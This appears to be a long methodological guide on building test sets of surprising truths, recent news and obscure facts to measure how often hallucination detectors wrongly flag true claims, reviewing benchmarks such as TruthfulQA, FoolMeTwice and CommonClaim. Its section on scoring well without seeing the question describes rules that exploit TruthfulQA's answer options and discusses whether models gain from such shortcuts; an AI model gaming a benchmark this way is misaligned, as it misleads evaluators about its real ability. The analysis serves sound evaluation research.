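Some of TruthfulQA's answers are open to dispute. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer on 100 questions. The researcher disagreed with them on seven, though they suspected that some of these were the researcher's mistakes. After this and a second check, they reworded 43 questions and estimated that careful readers would dispute 2–6% of their judgments.

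*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun et al., 2025) updated 238 questions with new correct answers. The original answers were not necessarily all false. If a list of accepted answers lacks a correct one, a test may wrongly mark a model down for giving it, but a claim made from another answer on the list can still be true.

One critic on the forum LessWrong wrote that many TruthfulQA questions were badly labelled. A TruthfulQA author replied that the critic had pointed to only one, but agreed that the set contains some mistakes, as almost all such benchmarks do. The critic conceded the point but noted that about 60% of the listed sources were Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia is adequate for many uncontroversial facts but a weak basis for claims about politics or conspiracy theories. Answers can also go out of date, which is another reason to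 recheck every claim.

### Scoring well without seeing the question

A separate criticism concerns the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which offers one true answer and several false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could often find the true answer without using the question.

One rule eliminates any option that would make another option true. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were right, "Water can be turned into wine" would be too. Only one option can be correct, so the first must be wrong. The other rule picks the odd one out, because the false answers often resemble each other. Turner had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply both rules to 256 questions it couldn't see, then guessed among the options on the smaller shortlist. This got about two thirds of the answers right, compared with 22% for random guessing.

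After reading a draft, Evans and colleagues responded with a new version of TruthfulQA that has only two options per question. They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in length and format. Models performed very similarly on the two versions, and nearly all scored higher on the new one. Evans and colleagues argued that models were therefore not exploiting the old version's extra options much, but they still recommended the new version.

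That argument rules out heavy use of the trick, but not occasional use, because random guessing between two options scores 50%. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 80% on the new version and about 69% on the old one. If it used Turner's rules instead of guessing, it would score about 87% on the old version. It could use the rules on half of the questions it didn't know, guess on the other half, and still score higher on the new version.

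A detector that is given one claim at a time can't use these rules, but it can use differences in wording. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the new version's answer pairs without the questions. It picked the true answer in 83% of the pairs held out from training. They treat this as evidence of shortcuts, but many of the answers are full sentences, so the model's accuracy may partly reflect factual knowledge. The text-only classifier described earlier has no knowledge of the world, so it is a fairer check on the rewritten claims.

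A later revision, which *DISCO* used, also corrected typos and removed outdated questions, leaving 791 questions. *TriEval* (2026) still took its test questions from the original 817. Its sample question is what CERN did in 2012. The answer, that it discovered the Higgs boson, is another true one that would make a poor test claim because it isn't surprising.

### A game of plausible claims

FoolMeTwice has far more claims than TruthfulQA, and they come from a game whose players wrote them to be hard to judge. Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues recruited Google employees to play the game, which they describe in *Fool Me Twice* (2021). An author gets a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim based on it, and marks the passage that proves or refutes the claim. Another player, the voter, then sees two claims by different authors and has to pick the false one.

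A voter who answers correctly straight away gets up to 120 points. That number falls as time passes and as the voter opens passages from Wikipedia, and the authors get the points the voter loses. If the voter picks the wrong claim, nobody scores for that vote. Authors therefore earn nothing when voters disbelieve a true claim outright, and do best by writing claims that voters get right only after a struggle.

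The game produced 12,968 claims, about half of them true. Voters mistook the true claim for the false one 20.4% of the time, showing that they found the true claim harder to believe. Votes like these could be a ready-made measure of human belief, but they have some drawbacks.

A vote depends on both claims, so a fairly believable true claim will lose to an even more believable false one. Votes from people who have already read the evidence also can't be used to grade how surprising a claim is.

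Many claims also have too few votes. Eisenschlos and colleagues estimated the share of correct votes for a claim as

(4 + c) / (5 + n)

where c of its n votes were correct. The added numbers pull claims with few votes towards the overall average of 80%. Without any correct votes, a claim needs at least four wrong ones to fall below 0.5. Only 25 claims did.

#### Collecting new judgments

The project page for Google Research's *Fool Me Twice* (2021) offers the claims and their evidence for download but does not list the votes. It also provides the game's code, and Google Research encourages others to run the game and release new data. It would be simpler for a tester to show people the existing claims one at a time.

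Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, did this with 200 claims, half true and half false. Without any evidence, people judged 59% of the claims correctly, not far above guessing. Sixteen people judged 20 claims each, an average of fewer than two judgments per claim, which is too few to grade individual claims. The low accuracy may mean that people disbelieved many of the true claims, or only that they didn't know the answers.

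To find true claims that most people reject, a tester can ask one group to label each true claim "true", "false" or "no idea", keep the claims that most people call false, and have a second group rate those again. Some claims will pass the first round by luck, as also happens when choosing claims by a model's credence. Suppose 20 people judge each of 1,000 true claims, and the tester keeps those that at least 14 call false. If everyone guessed at random between "true" and "false", about 58 claims would still pass.

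The "no idea" option matters because many hard claims in the game are obscure or convoluted. In a sample of 50 claims that both people and models got wrong, the most common difficulties were working out dates (26%), drawing inferences (26%) and unusual paraphrases (22%). One claim expressed the fact that a novel never mentioned God as criticism for taking "the Lord's title in vain". A tester should rewrite such claims in plain language before anyone rates them, or drop them.

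#### When the players were right to object

Selecting true claims that people reject also picks up false claims mislabeled as true. Eisenschlos and colleagues found that three of the 25 claims voters most often got wrong were incorrect, and removed them.

Two of the supposedly true claims printed in their paper also look wrong. One says Britain invaded Iceland after Iceland's union with Denmark ended, but Britain invaded in 1940, and one of the passages available to voters dates the vote on ending the union to May 1944. The other says the composer Darius Milhaud's son was also his second cousin because Milhaud had married a cousin, but a first cousin's child is a first cousin once removed. A detector could reasonably flag either claim, so the tester should check every selected claim against more than the passage its author chose.

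### When the label records common knowledge

CommonClaim, a set of 20,000 statements, looks even more convenient. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) generated the statements for *Explore, Establish, Exploit* by prompting GPT-3 with phrases such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:". Two people labelled each statement according to whether a typical person would know it to be true or false. They used a third label, "neither", for statements that were vague, obscure or matters of opinion.

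This suited Casper and colleagues, who wanted to find prompts that made a model say obviously false things. But under these rules, a surprising truth should end up as "false" or "neither", because a typical person wouldn't know it is true. A tester who took the labels as facts would penalize a detector for correctly accepting such a claim and reward one that followed popular opinion. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) used CommonClaim to test truth probes. A probe that agrees with the dataset's labels may have learned what people commonly believe.

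The labels also measure belief only roughly. The two people agreed on 60.5% of the statements, and on 11.7% one said "true" and the other "false".

A tester could still search for surprising truths among the 22% of statements labelled "false". These statements, about 4,400 in total, include "The child of identical twins is also a twin", and each would need a fact-check. GPT-3 often fabricated claims, so most of the checks would probably just confirm the "false" label.

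## Collecting surprising research findings and news events

News events after a model's knowledge cutoff and research that contradicted common expectations can provide surprising truths that are less familiar to models than corrected myths. The main difficulty with news is proving that the model's training data could not have included the event, and with research it is finding results that are both surprising and settled.

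### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, but it is an unreliable guide to what a model has learned. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about the news from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news stories, then kept those that people could not have answered reliably before the story came out. For example, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

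Each model answers every question or says it doesn't know. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference, and an algorithm looks for dates when the average score drops abruptly. The test also tracks refusals, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about a period its training data covers.

| Model | Published cutoff | Cutoff the model states | Drops in score |
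|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first drop and to 0.05 at the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs correspond to different stages of training. Events between the two drops make poor test items because the model can answer questions about only some of them.

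LLMLagBench estimates the earliest likely cutoff, but a tester needs a date after which no events appear in the model's training data. GPT-OSS-120B still averaged 0.19 on events after September 2023, and while some of that score may come from lucky guesses, some may come from training data. The tester should therefore use only events later than both the published cutoff and the last drop in the model's scores. For a model with downloadable weights, the release date is safer, since a fixed file can't contain later news. A company can update a model on its own servers, so the tester should repeat the date test whenever the version changes.

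Each event is also worth checking separately, with search turned off. Asking for the exact score of a match is better than asking who won, because a model can name the favourite without having seen the result. If the model repeatedly gets the score right, the tester should drop the event.

### Choosing events that few people expected

Bookmakers and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide probabilities that predate the outcome. The tester can use them as follows:

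1. List questions that the market settled after the model's cutoff, with the price at a fixed time before the outcome, such as one week.
2. Keep events that happened despite a price below 0.3 as surprising truths, and events that happened with a price above 0.7 as expected truths.
3. Write a matched event that did not happen for each one.
4. Add the price, the date of the event and the date it became public to the claim's record.

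The list of unlikely events has to be long because, if the prediction market's prices are accurate, only about 50 of 500 events priced at 0.1 will happen. Claims that the other 450 happened can be used as surprising falsehoods.

Prediction market prices can reflect news from after the model's training cutoff. By the time Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race in July 2024, traders thought it likely, though few people had expected it at the end of 2023. A tester who wants events that the model would rate as unlikely should use prices from around the cutoff, or measure the probability the model assigns to each event.

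Matches between two teams make good quartets. One for Llama 3.1 comes from cricket's 2024 men's T20 World Cup. Before the tournament, Afghanistan had never beaten Australia, and Ireland had never beaten India.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Afghanistan beat Australia at the 2024 men's T20 World Cup. | Ireland beat India at the 2024 men's T20 World Cup. |
| Expected | India beat Ireland at the 2024 men's T20 World Cup. | Australia beat Afghanistan at the 2024 men's T20 World Cup. |

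Each pair of teams met only once at the tournament, so the real result disproves the false claim. If the tester had invented a bridge collapse instead, the only evidence against it would be a lack of reports. A test that used only sport would be too narrow, but elections and court rulings also have outcomes that exclude the alternatives.

Scheduled events need separate treatment. A prompt in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) distinguishes what people had planned or announced before a cutoff from what had taken place. A model with data up to 2023 could accept that the 2024 Olympics opened in Paris because it knew the Games were due to be held there. For India's win over Ireland, it had only general knowledge about the teams. If every expected event in a test was on a published calendar, the model will have had more information about the expected events than about the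 surprising ones.

Real and invented events should also come in the same format. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a widely used collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. The tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that checked only for this tag would classify 99.6% of the articles correctly.

### Telling disbelief from ignorance

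ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. It might have done so because the event was implausible, or because it denied any event missing from its training data. Asking it about an unremarkable event from the same week would have been one way to find out.

A test set should therefore combine old and new events with expected and surprising ones. Suppose a detector flags true claims at these rates:

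| | Expected | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 5% | 20% |
| After the cutoff | 30% | 45% |

Surprise adds 15 points to the flag rate in each row, and being new adds 25. A tester who compared only old, expected events with new, surprising ones would see the combined gap of 40 points and might attribute all of it to surprise. If the detector had flagged 43% of the new, expected events, surprise would have added only two points after the cutoff, and the detector would be rejecting nearly half of all recent news regardless of content.

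False claims need the same split, which makes eight groups in all.

The date in a claim can cause a false alarm if the model treats it as a future date. Running the test with and without today's date in the prompt will show how much this matters. Refusals also need their own column in the results, because "I can't verify this" neither flags a claim nor passes it. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of 61,514 claims that fact-checkers had examined.

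That experiment also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. GPT-4o correctly judged 80% of claims made after its cutoff but only 73% of earlier ones. Saju and colleagues suggest that models may judge claims by their plausibility and writing style, and note that a claim made after the cutoff can concern an earlier event. Another possible explanation is that most of the newer claims were false, since fact-checkers tend to pick suspicious claims. A model that rejected anything unfamiliar would then score well while labeling many true claims as false.

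### How models judge genuine news

Three studies from 2026 tested models on real news. None rated how surprising the stories were, so they can't provide a false-positive rate for surprising events. They do show several other causes of false alarms.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used 40 true claims about events after October 2023 and 240 false claims that GPT-4o wrote about the same events. GPT-4o-mini, role-playing as various American adults, rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. True claims averaged 4.03 and false ones 3.25, and the ratings separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, so some of that difference may reflect writing style.

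The instructions changed the results considerably. When Guo and colleagues described common persuasion tactics to the model and added that such tactics don't make a claim false, the averages moved to 4.69 and 2.63. Describing the tactics without that reminder lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but didn't lower its average for false claims. A prompt that warns a detector about manipulation may therefore raise its false-positive rate, so a tester should use the exact prompt the detector will have in practice.

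#### Short news videos

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, combined two checkers that both used GPT-4o. One judged a video from its images, text and sound, and the other searched the web. A small neural network, trained on labelled videos, then weighed the two verdicts along with the video itself. The study used Chinese videos from Douyin and Kuaishou and English ones from TikTok. Its table of verdicts gives these rates:

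| | Real Chinese videos flagged | Fake Chinese videos flagged | Real TikTok videos flagged | Fake TikTok videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content checker | 14 of 238 (6%) | 153 of 304 (50%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 54 of 99 (55%) |
| Search checker | 95 of 238 (40%) | 217 of 304 (71%) | 101 of 200 (51%) | 85 of 99 (86%) |
| Final network | 54 of 238 (23%) | 280 of 304 (92%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 81 of 99 (82%) |

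Searching the web caught more fakes but also raised more false alarms, so retrieval may not protect surprising truths from being flagged as false. The final network did better overall, but Luo and colleagues chose it partly because it could learn patterns specific to each collection, so it may do worse on other videos.

One of the two errors Luo and colleagues give as examples involves a video of a construction-site accident in which a man fell and a steel rod went in at his armpit and out at the back of his head. The content checker classed the accident as "a highly improbable scenario" and labelled the video fake. The search checker found no credible report and also labelled it fake. Luo and colleagues point out that the accident may have happened somewhere with little English-language coverage, or that local reporters may have described it in other words. The search also excluded anything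 published after fact-checkers had examined the video.

The other example was a real video of Biden's mishaps on February 29, 2024. The content checker rejected it partly on the mistaken ground that February 2024 had only 28 days. This factual error should not be counted as rejecting an event because it was surprising. Testers should read a sample of the explanations given for false alarms before deciding what caused them.

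It also helps to record whether the detector's own search engine could find a page supporting each claim on the day of the test, because a false alarm when the detector had such a page is a different problem from one when it had none.

#### Celebrity gossip

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models without search access whether news articles were real or fake. The main comparison used only real articles, all from the GossipCop collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 had sorted them into 1,421 entertainment and 379 hard-news stories, and agreed with human coders on 93% of a sample.

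| Model | Real entertainment news flagged | Real hard news flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The low rates for Claude and Gemini are hard to interpret because Lai measured the detection rate only for DeepSeek, which caught 51% of fake entertainment stories.

Tabloid style doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. When Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten as hard news, DeepSeek flagged 10% both before and after, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. But the rewrites were also about 40% shorter, so style was not the only thing that changed. In a sample of 85 false alarms, the most common reasons were that the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify (34%) and that it treated entertainment journalism as unreliable (25%).

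Stories about celebrity divorces are seldom surprising, yet the topic alone was associated with gaps of 9 to 10 points in two models. A test set that took its surprising events from tabloids and its expected ones from political reporting could show a gap of that size even if surprise made no difference.

Single verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran the 249 entertainment stories that DeepSeek had flagged, using the same prompt and a randomness setting of zero, DeepSeek passed 94 of them (38%). It would presumably also have flagged some stories it had first passed, so the overall rate of flagging may be more stable than this suggests. Testers should still run each claim several times and use the average.

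### Forty policy findings

Social science is another source of surprising findings, because people have strong intuitions about what laws and incentives do. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collects 40 findings about the effects of policies and other events, nearly all from economics and social science. Each is supported by at least one peer-reviewed study with a credible method for identifying causes, and each is prominent enough that models had probably seen it in training. It classes 13 as obvious, six as ambiguous and 21 as counterintuitive. One counterintuitive finding is that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for late pickups, more parents came late.

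Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered a question about each finding ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials. For 26 findings, the models had to choose whether there would have been an increase, a decrease or no significant change without the policy. For the other 14, they answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rise in the minimum wage had reduced employment.

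In the main result, step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 on obvious findings but only by about 5 on counterintuitive ones. On the three-option questions, it raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for obvious findings and 14 for counterintuitive ones.

Yet average accuracy on those questions was almost the same for all three groups, at 68% for obvious findings, 73% for ambiguous ones and 69% for counterintuitive ones. The results for each prompt show how both can be true. The last column below is derived from the paper's overall figures.

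| Prompt | 8 counterintuitive findings | Other 18 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 97% |
| Detailed reasoning template | 85% | 98% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| "Some analysts" say the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |
| Average | 69% | 69% |

Counterintuitive findings were harder when the prompt asked for reasoning, but easier with the two prompts that hurt performance. Among the models, only GPT-4.1 did clearly worse on counterintuitive findings (43%) than on the three-option questions overall (52%). GPT-5.2 scored about 94% on both.

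Eight findings are also a very small sample. Accuracy was only 39% on the day-care fines and 38% on a finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime. It averaged about 79% on the other six, which is higher than on the obvious findings. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* calls intuitiveness the dominant factor because about two thirds of the variation in its statistical model was between individual findings. But the model had already accounted for the three categories, so that two thirds is variation the categories don't explain.

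#### Problems with the questions

The correct answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions was "no". Models got 98.7% of them right, but a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%. Thirteen of the questions concerned counterintuitive findings, and each asked about an effect that people might expect but that the research did not find. In a detector test, these would be plausible falsehoods that the model should reject, so they can't show whether it would wrongly reject a surprising truth.

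The three-option questions also require a model to reverse the finding, so it could know the finding and still answer wrongly. For example, fines made parents later, so the right answer is that lateness would "decrease" without them. When the right answer was "increase", 72% of errors were "decrease", which the paper attributes to intuition. But several of those questions were about obvious findings, such as the effect of California's tobacco controls on smoking. Intuition gives the right answer to these, so errors on them more likely came from overlooking the word "not".

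The grades are also uncertain. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the direction of all 40 findings without seeing the answers. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each got 25 or 26 right. Since only 19 findings were obvious or ambiguous, each person must have been right about at least six of the supposedly counterintuitive ones. They may have already known those results or found them believable.

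Some findings are also contested, unlike computer-checked mathematical results. The paper acknowledges that researchers still debate the effect of concealed-carry laws, the question models got wrong most often. A detector that flagged this claim might be responding to a real dispute, or to signs that the finding won't replicate.

### Writing research findings as claims

A tester can still use such findings after rewriting them as direct statements and asking new people to rate them. Results with a clear direction work better than results of "no significant effect", which are hard to state without a negation and may only mean that a study was too small. Here is a quartet from two of the findings:

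| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Late pickups rose after Israeli day-care centres began fining late parents in a 1998 experiment. | Smoking rose after California began its tobacco-control programme in the late 1980s. |
| Expected | Smoking fell after California began its tobacco-control programme in the late 1980s. | Late pickups fell after Israeli day-care centres began fining late parents in a 1998 experiment. |

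These claims leave less to dispute because they describe what happened after a policy in a particular place, not what such policies do in general. To balance the word "rose", another quartet could use a surprising fall, such as the finding that violent crime fell when violent films drew large audiences.

The day-care study is famous, so some raters will already know it and most models' training data will include it. More recent papers can provide less familiar surprises, but their publication dates are often misleading because the training data may include a preprint or a news report about a conference talk from a year earlier. The tester should record the date of the earliest public trace of each result and compare it with the model's training cutoff.

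## Collecting obscure facts with secure sources

Surprising findings and news events test how a detector handles claims that people or models have some reason to doubt. Obscure facts test whether the detector flags a true claim merely because the claim was absent from its model's training data.

*TailNLG* (2026), a dataset about little-known subjects, includes the fact that Doğan Güzel is a Turkish cartoonist. Few people outside Turkey have heard of him, but the claim is not odd. The French municipality of Bezonvaux is also little known, and its official population is zero because the Battle of Verdun destroyed the village in 1916 and France keeps the municipality as a memorial. By the earlier definitions, the claim about Güzel is obscure, while the one about Bezonvaux is a counterintuitive claim about an obscure subject. A detector that flags many claims of both kinds may be reacting to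 unfamiliarity rather than strangeness.

Without search, a detector has almost no way to tell an obscure truth from a matched falsehood, so it should give both a middling score. Whether it flags them then depends on the threshold. If unfamiliar claims all score 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 flags all of them and a threshold of 0.6 flags none.

### Judges that reject what they cannot check

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested judges on claims about 120 invented people, whom no model could have read about. A program gave each person a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport. These records determined which claims were true, and false claims replaced the recorded value with another from the same list. For some people, the judge also saw a sentence from a trusted source.

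| Claims about invented people | Flagged by phi4 | Flagged by Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| True, with a source | 1% | 35% |
| True, without a source | 100% | 100% |
| False | 99.5% | 100% |

Without a source, the judges rejected practically every claim, which makes the detection rate look excellent. This is partly due to the prompt, which described the judge as "a strict fact-checker" and allowed only "True" or "False". Claims about real but obscure people would make a fairer test, since it is debatable whether a judge should accept claims about people who don't exist.

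A follow-up, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), also let judges answer "Unsure" in some conditions. Showing them several copies of the same report moved their answers from "Unsure" to "True". An evidence checker that counts pages might therefore accept an obscure falsehood that many websites have copied.

Metales and Grabenheinrich also measured how much lower a probability a small model assigned to each claim than to its own preferred answer, which resembles the "lead" described earlier. At their chosen threshold, this measure flagged 76% of false claims that contradicted facts the model had learned, but only 27% of true claims and 29% of false claims about invented people. It flagged unfamiliar claims much less often than the judges did, but was no better at separating true ones from false ones (AUROC 0.49).

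### Choosing a source and drawing entries

Good sources include ship registers, museum catalogues, censuses and specialist databases of plants or minerals. An institution is responsible for each entry, and an identifier shows exactly which ship or plant the entry describes.

Volunteer-edited databases are riskier sources for obscure subjects. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes that popular entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, come from better articles and are more likely to have been checked manually. If obscure entries contain more errors, a detector that correctly flags them will seem to raise more false alarms.

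The tester should draw entries at random, because people who pick by hand tend to choose interesting ones. Quality filters can also remove the most obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) sampled 10,000 Wikipedia titles but required at least 2,000 characters of text and ten statements in Wikidata, a linked database. Those requirements suited the paper's aim of measuring what models know, but a test of obscure claims needs some of the subjects they exclude.

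Turning an entry into a sentence can introduce errors:

- **Namesakes.** In *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), an automatic check against Wikidata rejected 26 of 76 facts, but 24 of those rejections came from matching the wrong entry. A search for "Hamlet", for example, returned the 1948 film instead of the play.
- **Rounding.** In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often rejected claims that rounded a number, until the researchers changed its instructions.

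The sentence should therefore identify its subject clearly, copy figures exactly and give the date of the census or catalogue.

### Measuring obscurity

| Measure | What the tester counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia article | A famous subject can have obscure facts |
| Database size | Statements about the subject in Wikidata | Depends on what editors have added |
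| Corpus counts | Training documents that mention the subject and the answer together | The model may have had other training data |
| Model recall | How highly the model ranks the right answer | Applies to one model |

Page views are the easiest measure of obscurity to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) divides subjects into three groups, with cut-offs at 1,000 and 100,000 views a month. *TailNLG* sets its cut-off from the data instead, and classes a subject as obscure if it has too few Wikidata statements to be in the top 20%.

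Measures of popularity can disagree. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that the sports network ESPN had many links in a network of facts but appeared only once in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. A count this low for a well-known company suggests that the search missed some mentions.

The best use of a corpus is probably to count how often the subject and the answer appear together. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), this count tracked models' accuracy more closely than the popularity of either one alone. Specialist subjects may need a specialist corpus, but frequency in such a corpus can be a poor guide to what a model knows. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) counted how often medical concepts appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and found, at best, a very weak link between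 rarity and hallucination.

Testing whether a model can recall a fact directly measures how obscure the fact is to that model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that two models had answered confidently but wrongly, and measured where the first token of the right answer ranked among all possible next tokens. On obscure questions, the token's median rank was 42 for one model and 16 for the other, and it fell outside the top 100 on 35% and 19% of questions, respectively. On common trivia, it fell outside the top 100 on less than 8.3% of questions.

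### Confirming that the model does not know

As with news events, the tester should turn off search and ask several times for a detail that is hard to guess. For Doğan Güzel, the tester could ask for his profession but not his nationality, which a model could infer from his name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) similarly counts a model as recognising a person only if it gives a specific fact that the question doesn't reveal.

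Asking a model to choose between a true claim and a false version of it is a bad way to screen out individual facts the model knows. A model that guesses on 400 pairs will pick the true claim in about 200. If a tester drops those as "known", only the pairs in which the model chose the falsehood remain, and a detector based on that model will appear to do worse than chance. The method is still useful for checking the whole set, where a score between 45% and 55% on 400 pairs is consistent with guessing.

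### Swapping entries

The simplest matched falsehood exchanges the values of two entries from the same source. Étain, a town near Bezonvaux, has a few thousand residents.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | The French municipality of Bezonvaux has a population of zero. | The French municipality of Étain has a population of zero. |
| Expected | The French municipality of Étain has a population in the thousands. | The French municipality of Bezonvaux has a population in the thousands. |

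For an unremarkable claim, the tester could swap the professions of Güzel and another Turkish artist. The tester must check that the new profession isn't also correct, since a cartoonist may also paint.

The true and false values should be about equally well known. *Popular but Wrong* found that roughly 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. If the falsehoods contain the more famous names, a detector that favors familiar names will accept too many of them. To study the effect of popularity, a tester can use the same sentence for a famous subject and an obscure one, as *ComparisonQA* does with 283,000 question templates.

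A checker that has the right document can easily catch swaps. Giordano and Razniewski gave a model retrieved passages and asked whether they supported a fact. The model confirmed 91.5% of facts from Wikipedia but only 2.2% of swapped versions. A detector that flagged everything the model didn't confirm would have a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a detection rate of 97.8%. The passages came from a collection that included the original Wikipedia articles, so a checker searching for an obscure fact on the open web will probably do worse.

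Without documents, judges can also accept false claims. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples in which three judges all accepted a small change to a fact about a famous subject, such as moving the release of the film *Pacific Rim* from July 12 to July 14, 2013. All three rejected the change when given the reference.

### One researcher's life as the reference

For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors using a private source, his own memory. He is a software researcher, not a public figure, and knows of nobody else with his name.

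He writes that he tested 29 models, but his results table lists 33. Of those, 13 made no errors and the worst made at least ten. Models invented awards, gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and placed his postdoctoral work at universities other than Darmstadt. The error totals don't adjust for length. The longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong.

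Monperrus also tested whether models could find the errors. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 0.93. But it had a list of the known errors, so the test measured how well it matched the text to that list rather than what it knew about his life. It had made four errors when writing its own biography of him.

People can be certain of facts about themselves that no public record contains. One model wrote that Monperrus was interested in photography, and he can say that he isn't. Readers can look up the year of his doctorate, but they have to trust him about photography. They also can't easily settle inconsistencies, such as GPT-4's error count, which is eight in the text and seven in the table. And once he publishes the right answers, future models may train on them.

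Test builders could keep much of the certainty by recruiting many people and asking each for facts that a diploma or similar document supports. A second person would inspect the documents, and the tester would keep the claims private until after the test. These claims mainly suit detectors that don't use search, because detectors that look for evidence may find none.

### When reputable sources disagree

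An obscure fact may have no single right answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a benchmark built from such cases. The researchers sampled 4,127 apparent disagreements between web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, then used a model to turn them into 8,254 questions. After web searches, human review and the removal of duplicates, 1,094 questions remained, each with at least two answers supported by authoritative sources.

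Models had to answer from memory. Kimi-K3, the best of the 32 models, recalled both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. Answers tended to be more complete when more documents supported the rarer account, so a detector whose model has learned only the common account may flag the rarer one as a hallucination.

One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, and the accepted answers are August 26 and August 27, 1910. A claim with either date would pass a check against one source and fail against another, though that doesn't make both dates right. In the data released with *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a version of the question mentions sources that treat her baptism date as her "true birthday", which explains the later date.

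A tester should look for a second, independent source before accepting any obscure fact. If the sources disagree, the tester can drop the claim or name the source in it, as in "The 1921 census recorded 312 residents." That sentence can be true even if the census takers miscounted.

### Detector errors by popularity

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) sorts LLaMA-3-8B's answers to 12,293 questions by the subject's Wikipedia page views. It also divides the wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name. If blocking it changes the prediction a lot, the error counts as associated with the subject, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Otherwise, the error counts as unassociated and is usually a guess.

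| | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |

They then measured how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
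| Page views alone | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A subject's page views contain no information about the answer, yet they detected guesses as well as the answer's probability did. A detector could therefore score well on such data by flagging claims about obscure subjects, including true ones. The AUROCs don't show how often that happened. Among the least-viewed subjects, a detector that flagged every answer would have been right 95% of the time. Pairing each register entry with a swap removes the advantage of flagging obscure subjects.

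The same effect may explain why detectors in *DECK* (2026) generally did best on PopQA, a question set with many little-known subjects. Popularity is less useful for predicting which errors detectors miss. *The Detectability Gap* tested whether popularity explains wrong answers that stay the same across repeated samples, and found an AUROC of only 0.41 on PopQA.

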